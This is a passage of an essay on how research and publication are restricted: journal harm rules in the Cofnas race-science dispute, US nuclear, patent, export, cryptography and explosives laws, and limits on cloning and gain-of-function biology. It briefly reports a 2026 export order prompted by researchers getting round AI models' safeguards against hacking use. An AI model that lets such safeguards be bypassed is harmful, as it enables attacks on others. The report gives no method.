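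The editors of the journal, *Philosophical Psychology*, published a long note answering the criticisms they expected, including criticism of Cofnas's hereditarianism and his confidence about the pace of genetics (Inside Higher Ed, 2020). The philosopher Mark Alfano then started a petition asking the journal's leadership to resign, apologise or retract the paper (*Philosophers clash over race science paper*, Times Higher Education, 2020).

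Alfano was also one of nine academics who wrote a reply, *More Than Provocative, Less Than Scientific* (Larsen, De Cruz and colleagues, 2020). They objected that Cofnas assumed humanity divides into biologically distinct races, an idea that the study of human variation has refuted. They also denied that anyone was suppressing the question, noting that academics had argued about race and IQ continually since 1969 and that Cofnas cited plenty of their work. They said most geneticists ignore the question because they have more promising things to study, and they compared publishing Cofnas's paper to publishing creationism.

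The editors declined to print the reply but invited a revision. They wanted the critics to address Cofnas's article instead of the decision to publish it, and to say more about scholars who defend biological races. The nine critics refused, writing that it was neither scientifically nor morally acceptable to continually re-engage with people who deny a scientific consensus.

Their first objection may fail. In *Hereditarianism Without Races?* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2026), the philosopher Oliver Traldi imagines that Dayton high schools keep beating Akron's at basketball because genes for height happen to be more common in Dayton. The explanation is genetic even though "Dayton students" is not a biological category, so a hereditarian doesn't have to believe that races are natural kinds. The example only answers an objection to hereditarianism and is not evidence that it is true.

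The critics' comparison with creationism matters more for research policy. An editor who rejects a paper for bad science is doing an ordinary part of the job and doesn't threaten freedom of inquiry. But Larsen and his co-authors also object that the paper could please racists, and an editor who accepts both objections may not know which one decided the matter. It would help to ask whether the journal would have published an equally speculative paper with an egalitarian conclusion.

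### A publisher's rule on harm

In August 2022 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* made harm to groups an explicit ground for refusal. It announced in an editorial that it might reject or retract papers with the potential to undermine the dignity of human groups. Its publisher, Springer Nature, sets out similar criteria in *Editorial Principles and Guidance*. Researchers should be free to pursue lines of inquiry without fear of censorship, according to the guidance, but considerations of harm can "occasionally supersede" the pursuit of knowledge. Editors may ask for changes, and in severe cases refuse or retract content that

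- assumes that one human group is inherently superior or inferior to another;
- undermines a group's rights and dignity, or "could reasonably be perceived" to do so;
- disparages a person or group, directly or indirectly;
- presents a single privileged perspective as if it applied to everyone.

The publisher also expects authors to justify how they sort people into groups and to explain whether they controlled for other influences such as income, nutrition and pollution. These demands improve a paper whatever its results. The clause on rights and dignity, however, restricts papers by viewpoint in practice, because a study that found no difference between two groups would hardly ever fall under it. The clause also lets an editor act on a reasonable perception of harm without showing that anyone would be harmed.

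The online magazine Quillette (2022) criticised the editors for extending rules that protect research participants to people who do not take part. A writer for The Conversation argued that "harm", "right" and "dignity" are so hard to define that any group with an interest at stake could demand a retraction. Research often informs decisions about who should have which rights, and someone usually dislikes the findings. If a study found that pupils at a religious sect's schools learned little, the sect could plausibly call that an attack on its dignity, and the pupils would suffer if an editor agreed.

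A rejected author can try another publisher, but this option is less useful than it sounds because one company owns about 3,000 journals. It does not help an author whose published paper has been retracted.

### Benevolent censors

Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, argue that such rules are part of a wider pattern of scientific censorship, which they define as obstructing an idea "for reasons other than low scientific quality". Like Crable and colleagues, they think scientists now do much of the censoring in democracies, but they add that these scientists often act out of kindness, to protect a vulnerable group or a colleague's career.

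When the economist Roland Fryer found no racial differences in police shootings, colleagues took him aside and told him, "Don't publish this. You'll ruin your career." Fryer, who is Black and grew up poor, published anyway. Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues (2024) mention his case in *Reply to Darlow and Gray* to answer critics who thought some censorship was necessary to prevent harm.

The 2023 paper only reviews existing data. It draws on a database kept by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group. The database lists 486 scholars targeted for their teaching or research between 2000 and June 2023, most commonly over race. In 64 cases academics targeted a peer's scholarship, and nearly all of these involved concerns about harm, which supports the claim about motives. The data don't show that censorship is common, since 486 cases is about 20 a year in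 a country with over a million academics, and not everyone who was targeted was punished.

Surveys suggest that informal pressure is more common than formal discipline. In one national survey of American faculty, 34% said peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, while 4% to 11% had faced discipline or threats of it for teaching or research. In another survey, of 468 psychology professors, those who believed taboo conclusions were true censored themselves more. If so, psychologists' public statements exaggerate how far they agree, which complicates any appeal to consensus, including the one Larsen and his co-authors make. Some of the survey evidence is weaker; Clark and her co-authors later conceded that a New Zealand survey they had cited had a very low response rate.

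Criticism is also easy to mistake for censorship. Jensen struggled to find a publisher for a major book and faced calls for his expulsion from the American Psychological Association. But Kourany writes that much of the academic hostility towards him was legitimate scientific criticism, even if egalitarian politics motivated it and made it more bitter. Clark and her co-authors agree that scientists who write bad papers may wrongly think they have been censored.

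Clark and her co-authors propose an experiment in which researchers send journals manuscripts with identical methods and opposite results, then compare the rejections. Stephen Ceci and colleagues did something similar with ethics boards, which were more likely to reject a proposal to test for discrimination against white men than an otherwise identical one about women and minorities. The boards cited flaws such as small samples, but did not apply the same standard to both proposals. Clark and her co-authors also propose asking people to forecast the harm from a controversial paper and checking the forecasts later. Kitcher's argument needs this kind of test because it depends on a prediction about how the public will react.

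The 39 authors disagree about where to draw the line. They accept that weighing harms before publication may be reasonable when the harms are extreme, tangible and demonstrable, as with research that raises the risk of a pandemic. The harm research does by changing what people believe is often real, but nobody has yet measured it well enough to meet that standard.

### Conscience, journals, funders and courts

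A personal duty to refrain from such research is the mildest of these limits, and the only one Kitcher defends. Stephen Ceci and Wendy Williams (2009) reject even this duty, although they think the gaps in test scores are environmental. They argue that racial hatred is older than the research and that censuring scientists doesn't end it.

Springer Nature defends journals that refuse papers on grounds of harm. Larsen and his co-authors defend refusal mainly on grounds of quality, while Clark and her co-authors want journals to open their decisions to inspection before anyone trusts them with a harm test. The philosopher D. Hicks goes further and argues that the odious moral views of racist and sexist scientists are reason enough to marginalise them. This would mean judging scientists by their opinions instead of their papers. Losing influence among colleagues is far from persecution, but a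 university that dismissed people on this principle would be punishing them for their beliefs.

Funders have to turn down most proposals anyway, so refusing one imposes less on a researcher than retracting a finished paper. Crable and colleagues say that withholding money from a topic is not censorship in itself, though they worry when the reasons are political. Kitcher objects that withholding money wouldn't work. Funders or ethics boards could apply Kourany's restrictions without making any research a crime. But she and Carrier accept that the law may forbid some research, since they approve of bans on human cloning.

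Kitcher rejects a criminal law outright, and neither the publisher's guidance nor the nine critics' reply calls for one. But criminal law may soon be tested in Belgium. Arden (2026), in *Nathan Cofnas and Belgium’s Thought-Crime Case*, writes that Unia, the country's equality body, is preparing a criminal case against Cofnas, who now works at Ghent University. According to Aigner (2026), in *The Return of Race Science*, the recent uproar began in August 2026 with accusations Cofnas made against a Cambridge professor, Jason Arday, rather than with a research paper. Bales (2026), in *Nathan Cofnas and America’s Protection for Anti-Black Racism*, reports that Ghent reinstated Cofnas after pressure from the US State Department. Whether a prosecution would restrict research depends on whether the charge concerns his treatment of a named person or a hypothesis about genes.

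Campaigners have also urged Oxford University to cancel a student event with Cofnas. The journalist Alan Rusbridger, who calls Cofnas's claims pitiful, argues in *Silencing Jason Arday’s accuser only makes him a martyr* that people should challenge them instead. Kitcher similarly warned in 2001 that opponents of a ban would call themselves heirs of Galileo.

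## When publishing or teaching becomes a crime

Few critics of research on race and intelligence want the researchers imprisoned. American law does make some publishing and teaching a crime, but because of what people could do with the information rather than what they might come to believe.

US law has no general offence of spreading dangerous knowledge. Congress and federal agencies have written separate rules for nuclear weapons, inventions, exports, explosives and terrorist groups, and a lecture that is lawful under one can be criminal under another. The Congressional Research Service (2003) lists the Atomic Energy Act and patent secrecy among the federal controls on privately produced technical information. Courts can strike down any of these rules under the First Amendment, and they are most suspicious of prior restraint, which blocks speech before it is published. In 1931 the Supreme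 Court allowed prior restraint only in narrow exceptions, such as stopping the publication of troopships' sailing dates in wartime.

### Secret from birth

Nuclear weapons information is secret automatically, whereas most other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on making special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Officials call such data "born classified". On the government's reading, a bomb design that a physicist with no security clearance works out at home is Restricted Data as soon as she writes it down.

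Congress nearly adopted the opposite rule. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), the first draft of the original act, from December 1945, gave priority to the free spread of basic science and tried to separate that science from the techniques for applying it. After news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, senators dropped the distinction and renamed the section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". They conceded in their report that other countries could and would discover the same facts. Officials later applied the act very broadly, and once classified a lecture by a Soviet citizen.

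The penalties depend on the speaker's state of mind. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, someone who discloses the data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign country an advantage can go to prison for life. Someone without that intention who has "reason to believe" the data will have that effect faces up to ten years. Having obtained the data lawfully is not a defence. A separate section sets a fine of up to $12,500 for officials and contractors who knowingly pass Restricted Data to someone without authorisation.

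### The H-bomb article

In 1979 the government used the act against *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had written an article for it on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance, and the government never argued that he had seen classified papers. He had read public sources, interviewed people and made good guesses. He wanted to show that secrecy about the bomb was largely an illusion that kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear weapons.

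In February the managing editor sent the Department of Energy a copy of the article and asked it to check the facts. Officials said much of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts so the magazine could publish the rest. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March that he believed was the first prior restraint of its kind in American history. Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different because the study was history, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and no specific statute had forbidden publication.

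Judge Robert Warren did not think Morland had written a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes heavy industry and a large team of scientists. But he found that the article correctly explained concepts that were not public, and that it could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive lines of research. He saw a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but a later court could repair the damage, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

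The argument resembles Hans Jonas's rule that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, and it has the same weakness. Warren had good evidence for the first step, including an affidavit from Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked on the bomb. But he had no evidence about how likely the article was to lead to a nuclear war, and he did not try to estimate it. A judge who reasons this way will nearly always side with the government when the weapon is terrible enough.

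Warren also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Most debates about the bomb don't require them, but Morland wanted to show that a reporter without clearance could find the details, and he could hardly prove it without printing some. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, urged both sides to settle out of court and warned that genetic engineering might one day cause similar conflicts. Warren offered mediation, but the magazine turned it down.

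The case for secrecy soon weakened. For several years, two government reports on hydrogen bombs had been on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, where anyone could read them. Someone had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed all three concepts the government regarded as the essential secret. In June, Warren still kept the injunction. He held that an accidental release does not put a document in the public domain, and he couldn't tell whether any foreign scientist had read the reports.

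In September a small newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the Justice Department dropped its case a day later. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. In the final 1980 settlement, the government agreed not to prosecute anyone, and the magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000.

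The government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled, so nobody knows whether the Constitution allows the state to treat a private citizen's own ideas as secret from the moment they arise. Warren's order binds no other court. The First Amendment Encyclopedia counts it among the few American decisions that have blocked a story from being published.

The Department of Energy told Congress that the act had worked. When Representative Paul McCloskey asked whether the threat of the law had become more powerful than the law itself, one of the department's lawyers replied that this "may very well be true". The House Committee on Government Operations also wondered why officials had sued, since the lawsuit confirmed that Morland was right. The secretary of defense had sworn that the article was broadly correct, which a foreign weapons designer could not have learned from the article alone.

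### Inventions nobody may describe

A patent normally gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for publishing the details of the invention. But under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if the head of a defence agency thinks that disclosing an invention "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An inventor who discloses it anyway can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years.

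The act covers private inventors who have never taken government money or seen a classified document. Patent officials may question an agency's request but can't refuse it. The House Committee on Government Operations found that between 4,100 and 5,100 orders were in force at any time in the two decades after 1958, and that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. Inventors are entitled to compensation, but since 1945 they had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department, about one for every thousand orders.

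A written description of a product was often more dangerous than the product itself. During the Second World War, the Navy had a paint that kept barnacles off its ships. The Navy's patent lawyer told Congress in 1950 that he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to copy it within a reasonable time. He said a patent application deserved secrecy, however, because it contained "the complete story".

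An inventor who doesn't apply for a patent can't receive a secrecy order and may publish. Admiral Bobby Inman, who ran the National Security Agency (NSA) in the late 1970s, argued that secrecy orders therefore don't interfere with academic freedom, because people who seek patents want profit rather than open discussion. He had a point about the typical inventor, but universities patent discoveries too, and professors who seek patents still expect to discuss their work with colleagues.

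### When telling someone is an export

Export controls were written for goods that cross a border, but they also apply to conversations. The Commerce Department controls technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department controls arms. Both treat the release of controlled technical data to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The Commerce rule's term for this, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is "deemed export". An American engineer can therefore commit an export offence by explaining a controlled drawing to a foreign graduate student in Ohio. Permanent residents count as Americans for this purpose.

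In February 1980 the Commerce Department used its rules to keep foreign scientists out of a California conference on new computer technology. It relented when the State Department objected, but put conditions on what the speakers could share. Disputes like this led the National Academy of Sciences to study the subject. Its panel reported in 1982 that open university research accounted for very little of the technology reaching the Soviet Union.

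President Reagan's directive NSDD-189 followed in September 1985 and remains the main American policy on openness in science. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It does not cover industrial design and production, or research that a company keeps to itself. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research, the government is supposed to classify it. Otherwise, officials may not restrict how scientists conduct or report it unless a federal statute allows them to.

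That exception is large, because the Atomic Energy Act and the export control laws are both statutes. A president could also withdraw the directive without asking Congress. In practice, universities get more protection from the export rules than from the directive, because the rules exempt published information and the results of fundamental research. The Dutch government made Ron Fouchier get a licence to send his manuscript to a foreign journal, but the US Commerce Department's rules exempt that step. A university that lets a sponsor veto publication usually loses the exemption for that project and then has to check its students' citizenship.

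### Professor Roth's students

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, is the best-known academic to go to prison for ignoring these limits. He worked on a US Air Force contract, held by a small Knoxville company, to control the flight of military drones with plasma (electrically charged gas). The contract was subject to arms export rules, but Roth gave two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, access to controlled data without a licence. In 2006 he also took project data on a lecture trip to China, although the university's export control officer had warned him about it.

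In 2008 a jury convicted Roth of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen counts under the Arms Export Control Act, and he received a four-year sentence. Roth maintained that the project was ordinary university research. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2011, holding that prosecutors had to prove he knew he was breaking the law, but not that he knew the data were on the government's list of controlled arms.

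Roth's conviction was not persecution. The government didn't care what he concluded about plasma, and it would have granted or refused him a licence on the same grounds as anyone else. The warning also makes it hard to believe that he broke the law by accident. But the link to nationality is troubling. Prosecutors charged neither student, and Roth could lawfully have taught the same material to an American who planned to sell it to China, as long as he didn't know of the plan. Nationality is a crude guide to what someone will do with data, although the government can use it to identify which country could put pressure on the person later.

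In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the idea of a deemed export much further. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that it told the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, wherever they were. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order required a licence for such access and covered even foreigners on Anthropic's American staff. The government had heard that researchers could get round the safeguards against using the models for hacking. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it shut both models off for everyone.

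Lawyers doubted that the department had this power. A user who reads a model's answers never sees its weights, the numbers that make it work, and the department had said in three published opinions since 2009 that remote access to software was not an export. The Harvard Law Review essay considers the objection that a rival could train its own model on the answers. Anyone with enough patience can also work out an ordinary program's source code from the program, yet the rules don't treat handing over such a program in the United States as a deemed export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful.

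### From Davida's cipher to Bernstein's code

Cryptography, the mathematics of secret messages, is the field where the American government tried hardest to control ideas that were not automatically classified from the moment they were conceived. In 1976 and 1977 academics published the first methods that let strangers communicate secretly without sharing a key beforehand. Much of the internet's security later depended on these methods. The NSA, which protects American government messages and intercepts foreign ones, feared that other countries would learn to hide their messages.

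In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its members could be breaking export law if they discussed their research. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own. In April 1978 the agency had a secrecy order placed on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee whose research was publicly funded. After the press took up the case, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, called the order a bureaucratic error because the material had already been published. He had personally approved another order, on a device for scrambling radio conversations, because his advisers disagreed about it and he thought the agency should err on the side of national security when in doubt.

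Inman wanted powers over cryptography like those in the Atomic Energy Act but didn't get them. The House Committee on Government Operations found no legal basis for treating private ideas in cryptography as born classified. Justice Department lawyers had already concluded in May 1978 that it was unconstitutional to require researchers to get a licence before publishing such ideas. Neither the department nor the White House released the lawyers' opinion, and a House subcommittee printed it in 1980.

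The NSA had more success with money and persuasion. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the new methods, that it would not pay for parts of his research. The NSA wanted to fund those parts itself. Adleman objected that he had not applied to the NSA, and wondered what would happen if it decided to classify his results. The next year a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, and for some years many did.

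The export rules stayed in force until Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged them. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, as though he were exporting weapons. He sued in 1995. A district judge ruled that source code, the text of a program as people write it, is speech, and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In 1999 an appeals panel agreed, two to one.

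By then the rules had become hard to defend on practical grounds. People could export a printed book of encryption code but not a disk with the same code, so one group of programmers shipped books abroad and scanned them. The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the controls on code that anyone could download. As in the *Progressive* case, the government backed down before a higher court could settle the question. Bernstein's case ended in 2003 without a final ruling on the rules he had challenged.

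### Silence without an order

In December 2026 two companies withheld details of a cryptographic discovery, though no law seems to have required it. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and its main competitor, OpenAI, reported that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They will not publish their methods, as Constantin (2026) also reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, and they are withholding the exact dates of the discoveries.

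The companies do publish attacks on codes that nobody yet relies on. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack on HAWK, a new digital signature design, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The December weaknesses do affect systems in use, so anyone who learned the methods might be able to read or forge messages before the systems' owners could change to newer standards without the flaws. Both companies plan to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027.

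The companies imposed this hazard-based restriction on themselves, with a better justification than the NSA had in 1978. The danger is specific and defenders know how to remove it, so the case for secrecy weakens as they make progress. But the companies haven't promised to publish once the danger is gone. Until they publish, outside cryptographers can't check the results or look for related flaws, and the public has to trust two firms and a government that has its own uses for broken codes.

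By making the announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI also told their rivals outright that there are weaknesses to find. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had less to go on in 1942, when he noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. But the companies had little choice if they wanted people to replace the weak systems quickly. A mathematician who found the same weaknesses independently could probably publish them without breaking federal law, as long as she had not used classified information or received a secrecy order on a patent application.

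### Teaching with a crime in mind

Explosives are an older danger, and whether teaching someone to make them is a crime depends on the teacher's intent. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Congress asked the Justice Department whether it could ban bomb-making manuals. The department reported in 1997 that the instructions were easy to find in libraries and bookshops, and that the First Amendment would allow a ban only if it were limited to people who intended the instructions to be used for a crime or knew that they would be.

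Congress followed this advice in 1999 with section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, Title 18. The section covers explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, including biological and chemical weapons. It forbids teaching or distributing information about how to make or use them with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It also forbids giving the information to someone while knowing that they intend to use it for such a crime. The maximum sentence is twenty years.

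A chemist who publishes a textbook on explosives is safe even if she's fairly sure that one reader in a million will misuse it. To be guilty under this rule, she has to want a reader to commit a crime or know that a specific reader plans to. The rule protects nearly all scientific publishing, but it would also protect a reckless scientist who, out of vanity, posted instructions for causing a plague, unless some other law applied.

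Proving intent can bring a defendant's opinions into court. In 2003 Sherman Austin, a young anarchist in California, received a one-year sentence after pleading guilty under section 842(p). His website had carried a guide to explosives that someone else had written. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, posted the guide on his website to criticise the prosecution and was not charged. The statute is supposed to treat people differently according to their intentions, but much of what distinguished Austin from Touretzky was politics. A prosecutor who disliked anarchists could easily mistake hostility to the government for a plan to attack it.

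Another federal statute forbids giving "material support", including training and expert advice, to any organisation that the State Department has listed as a foreign terrorist organisation, even if the person giving it intends no violence. The PKK, the armed Kurdish group at the centre of the Turkish academics' trials, is on that list. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights group, wanted to teach the PKK how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Congress could make this teaching a crime.

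Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that even peaceful help can free a group's resources for violence and make it look legitimate. A group might also use negotiations to gain time to rearm. To be convicted, the teacher need only know that the organisation is on the list or engages in terrorism. Roberts stressed that people remain free to praise the PKK, write in its favour or even join it, as long as they don't work under its direction or coordinate their work with it.

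Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in *Holder*, would have required proof that the teacher knew or intended that the training would help the group's violence. He saw no good evidence that lessons in petitioning the United Nations would do so. His objection is persuasive, because the majority relied heavily on the government's general judgement about terrorist groups and said little about this course. Unlike training in explosives, where the knowledge itself is dangerous, the course was supposedly dangerous only because of who was learning.

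### One lecture on demolition

Suppose an engineer lectures on how to bring down a disused bridge with explosives. Her legal position depends on where she got her material, who is in the audience, and what she knows or hopes they will do.

| What she teaches, to whom and why | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Textbook material, in a class open to anyone, to train engineers | Lawful |
| The same lecture with one slide from a classified army report, shown to people without clearance | A crime if she knows the slide is secret and could harm national defence |
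| The same lecture with her own idea for using the charges to set off a nuclear weapon | Restricted Data from birth. A crime if she has reason to believe it will injure the United States or help another country, though no appeals court has tested the rule against a private person's own idea |
| Unpublished data from an unclassified arms contract, taught only to US citizens and permanent residents | Lawful under the export rules |
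| The same contract data, with a student on a foreign visa in the room | A crime if she has no licence and knows that she needs one |
| Textbook material, taught at the request of a listed terrorist group that wants to clear ruined bridges after a ceasefire | A crime if she knows what the group is |
| Textbook material, taught to a man who has told her that he plans to blow up a federal courthouse | A crime under section 842(p), even if she hopes he will fail |
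| Textbook material, in a class open to anyone, in the hope that someone will blow up the courthouse | A crime under section 842(p), even if nobody tries |

The first and last lectures could match word for word. If she also told the class that the government deserved to fall, that remark alone would be lawful. Since 1969 the Supreme Court has protected even the advocacy of violence unless the speaker intends to provoke immediate lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. But a prosecutor could read the remark to the jury as evidence of what she hoped her students would do.

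## How limits have been drawn around dangerous biology

Limits on dangerous biology have to describe the work itself. They can't depend on intent, as a ban on teaching bomb-making can, because a virus can escape from a laboratory where everyone means well. A broad description stops harmless research, but narrowing it risks missing the experiment that caused the worry. The philosopher Heather Douglas told New Humanist that bans on research have to be explicit, open to debate and precise. Her example of a "mushy" ban is the Dickey Amendment of 1996, which barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". The agency took this as a ban on all research into gun violence, and Congress didn't correct that reading until 2018.

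Since 1974, scientists, legislators and officials have tried to set limits in five fields of biology, with very uneven results.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium got out, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere, in a published letter, to voluntarily hold off on two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The second would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into a form that bacteria could copy. The scientists asked only for caution with other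 animal DNA.

The moratorium had no legal force, but scientists seem to have observed it almost everywhere. In February 1975 about 140 of them, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide what should replace it. They settled on graded containment, with stricter laboratory precautions for experiments with greater possible risks. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. The moratorium had been a substantive, hazard-based restriction, and Asilomar turned most of it into an incidental one. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote the scheme into guidelines for the institutions it funded.

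The guidelines restricted some harmless work. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene in bacteria had to take the experiment to Porton Down, a British military site, because the guidelines required the highest level of containment. The attempt failed. That same year, a rival group working with the company Genentech made human insulin in bacteria using chemically assembled DNA, which the guidelines restricted much less.

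By then most biologists had concluded that the weakened bacteria were very unlikely to survive in people. NIH began to relax the guidelines, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. Congress had considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 but passed none, which was probably lucky, since a statute would have been much harder to loosen.

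The guidelines also missed some dangerous work because they define their scope by technique. A laboratory that grows a natural pathogen without altering its DNA falls outside them. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the nearly 50-year-old guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards and remove red tape from low-risk research. The comparison table NIH (2026) published with the draft policy lists unmodified disease agents and toxins among the additions.

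### Fourteen definitions of a clone

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. American state legislators soon began introducing bills against human cloning, eventually in at least 26 states. The bills defined human cloning in at least 14 different ways.

Some of these bills forbade the cloning of any cell or molecule. Biologists call copying a stretch of DNA "cloning" a gene, so the wording would have outlawed nearly all genetic research. Bills in five states, including New York and Indiana, defined cloning as growing a human being from the cells of a genetically identical one by asexual reproduction. That definition fits growing a plant from a cutting, but not the method scientists used to make Dolly, which was to move the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg whose own nucleus had been removed. The bills would therefore have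 missed the one procedure their sponsors feared.

Most of the worst wording never became law. About fifteen states now forbid cloning to produce children, but Congress has passed no ban. The House of Representatives approved one in 2001 and again in 2003, but both bills failed in the Senate because they also covered embryos cloned for research. Supporters of the wider ban would not accept a ban only on cloning to produce children, even though that part was popular.

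British legislators made a similar mistake and then fixed it. A 1990 statute regulated embryos but defined them by fertilisation, and in November 2001 a judge ruled that it didn't cover cloned embryos, which are created without fertilisation. Within three weeks Parliament made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. The offence is defined in a single sentence, which doesn't cover identical twins or a biologist copying a gene. It works because it prohibits one act, which a doctor could hardly commit without noticing, rather than trying to define a field of research.

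### He Jiankui's crime

China's best-known prosecution of a biologist also concerned placing embryos in a woman. In November 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. He had forged the ethical approval for the experiment (New Humanist). The girls could not consent to the risk of harmful changes elsewhere in their DNA, and doctors already had safer ways to protect a child from an infected father.

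In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. The trial was closed, officially to protect privacy, so outsiders can't check all the evidence.

Even so, it is fairly clear that the court punished him for what he did to people. Many other scientists had asked whether editing could remove a gene from a human embryo. In 2015 a team in Guangzhou published the first attempt to edit human embryos, using ones that could not have developed into babies, and nobody prosecuted them. He would have faced the same charge if the editing had failed completely, or if he had announced that nobody should repeat it.

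Prosecutors in the He Jiankui case had to rely on a general offence because China had only guidelines on edited embryos, not a criminal law. Since March 2021 it has been a crime there to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, with a maximum of seven years in prison for the most serious cases. Like the British law, the new offence applies to implantation rather than laboratory research.

### What counts as gain of function

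Virology offers no such convenient step, because a dangerous virus poses a risk as soon as someone makes it. The usual name for the disputed work, "gain of function," is also too broad to mark a limit. The U.S. Government (2014) explained it as any change that gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it already has, which would include engineering a bacterium to make insulin. Officials have therefore had to specify which gains they mean, and they have defined them differently each time.

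| Rule | Agents covered | Work covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Work reasonably expected to make them more harmful, or more transmissible, in mammals by the respiratory route | No new federal funding |
| 2017 review rules | Pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death | Work expected to create such a pathogen by making one more transmissible or more virulent | Extra review before funding |
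| May 2025 executive order | Any infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease | Work that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes and could have significant consequences for society | Suspension of federal funding |
| July 2026 policy | Any biological agent that could harm people, animals, plants or the environment, among other things | Work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society | No federal funding |

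Pandora Report's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2024) quotes the wording of the 2014 pause, which had the advantage of naming the viruses it covered. But the pause also halted work that few people feared. NIH later let ten of the 21 halted projects resume, including studies meant to develop an animal model for testing MERS treatments.

The 2017 rules erred in the other direction. The review panel saw only a handful of projects in its first years because funding staff decided what to send it. NIH did not refer the bat coronavirus research it funded in Wuhan, reasoning that nobody had shown those viruses could infect people. NIH may have read the definition correctly, but as a result the panel didn't examine the sort of work that later caused the most suspicion.

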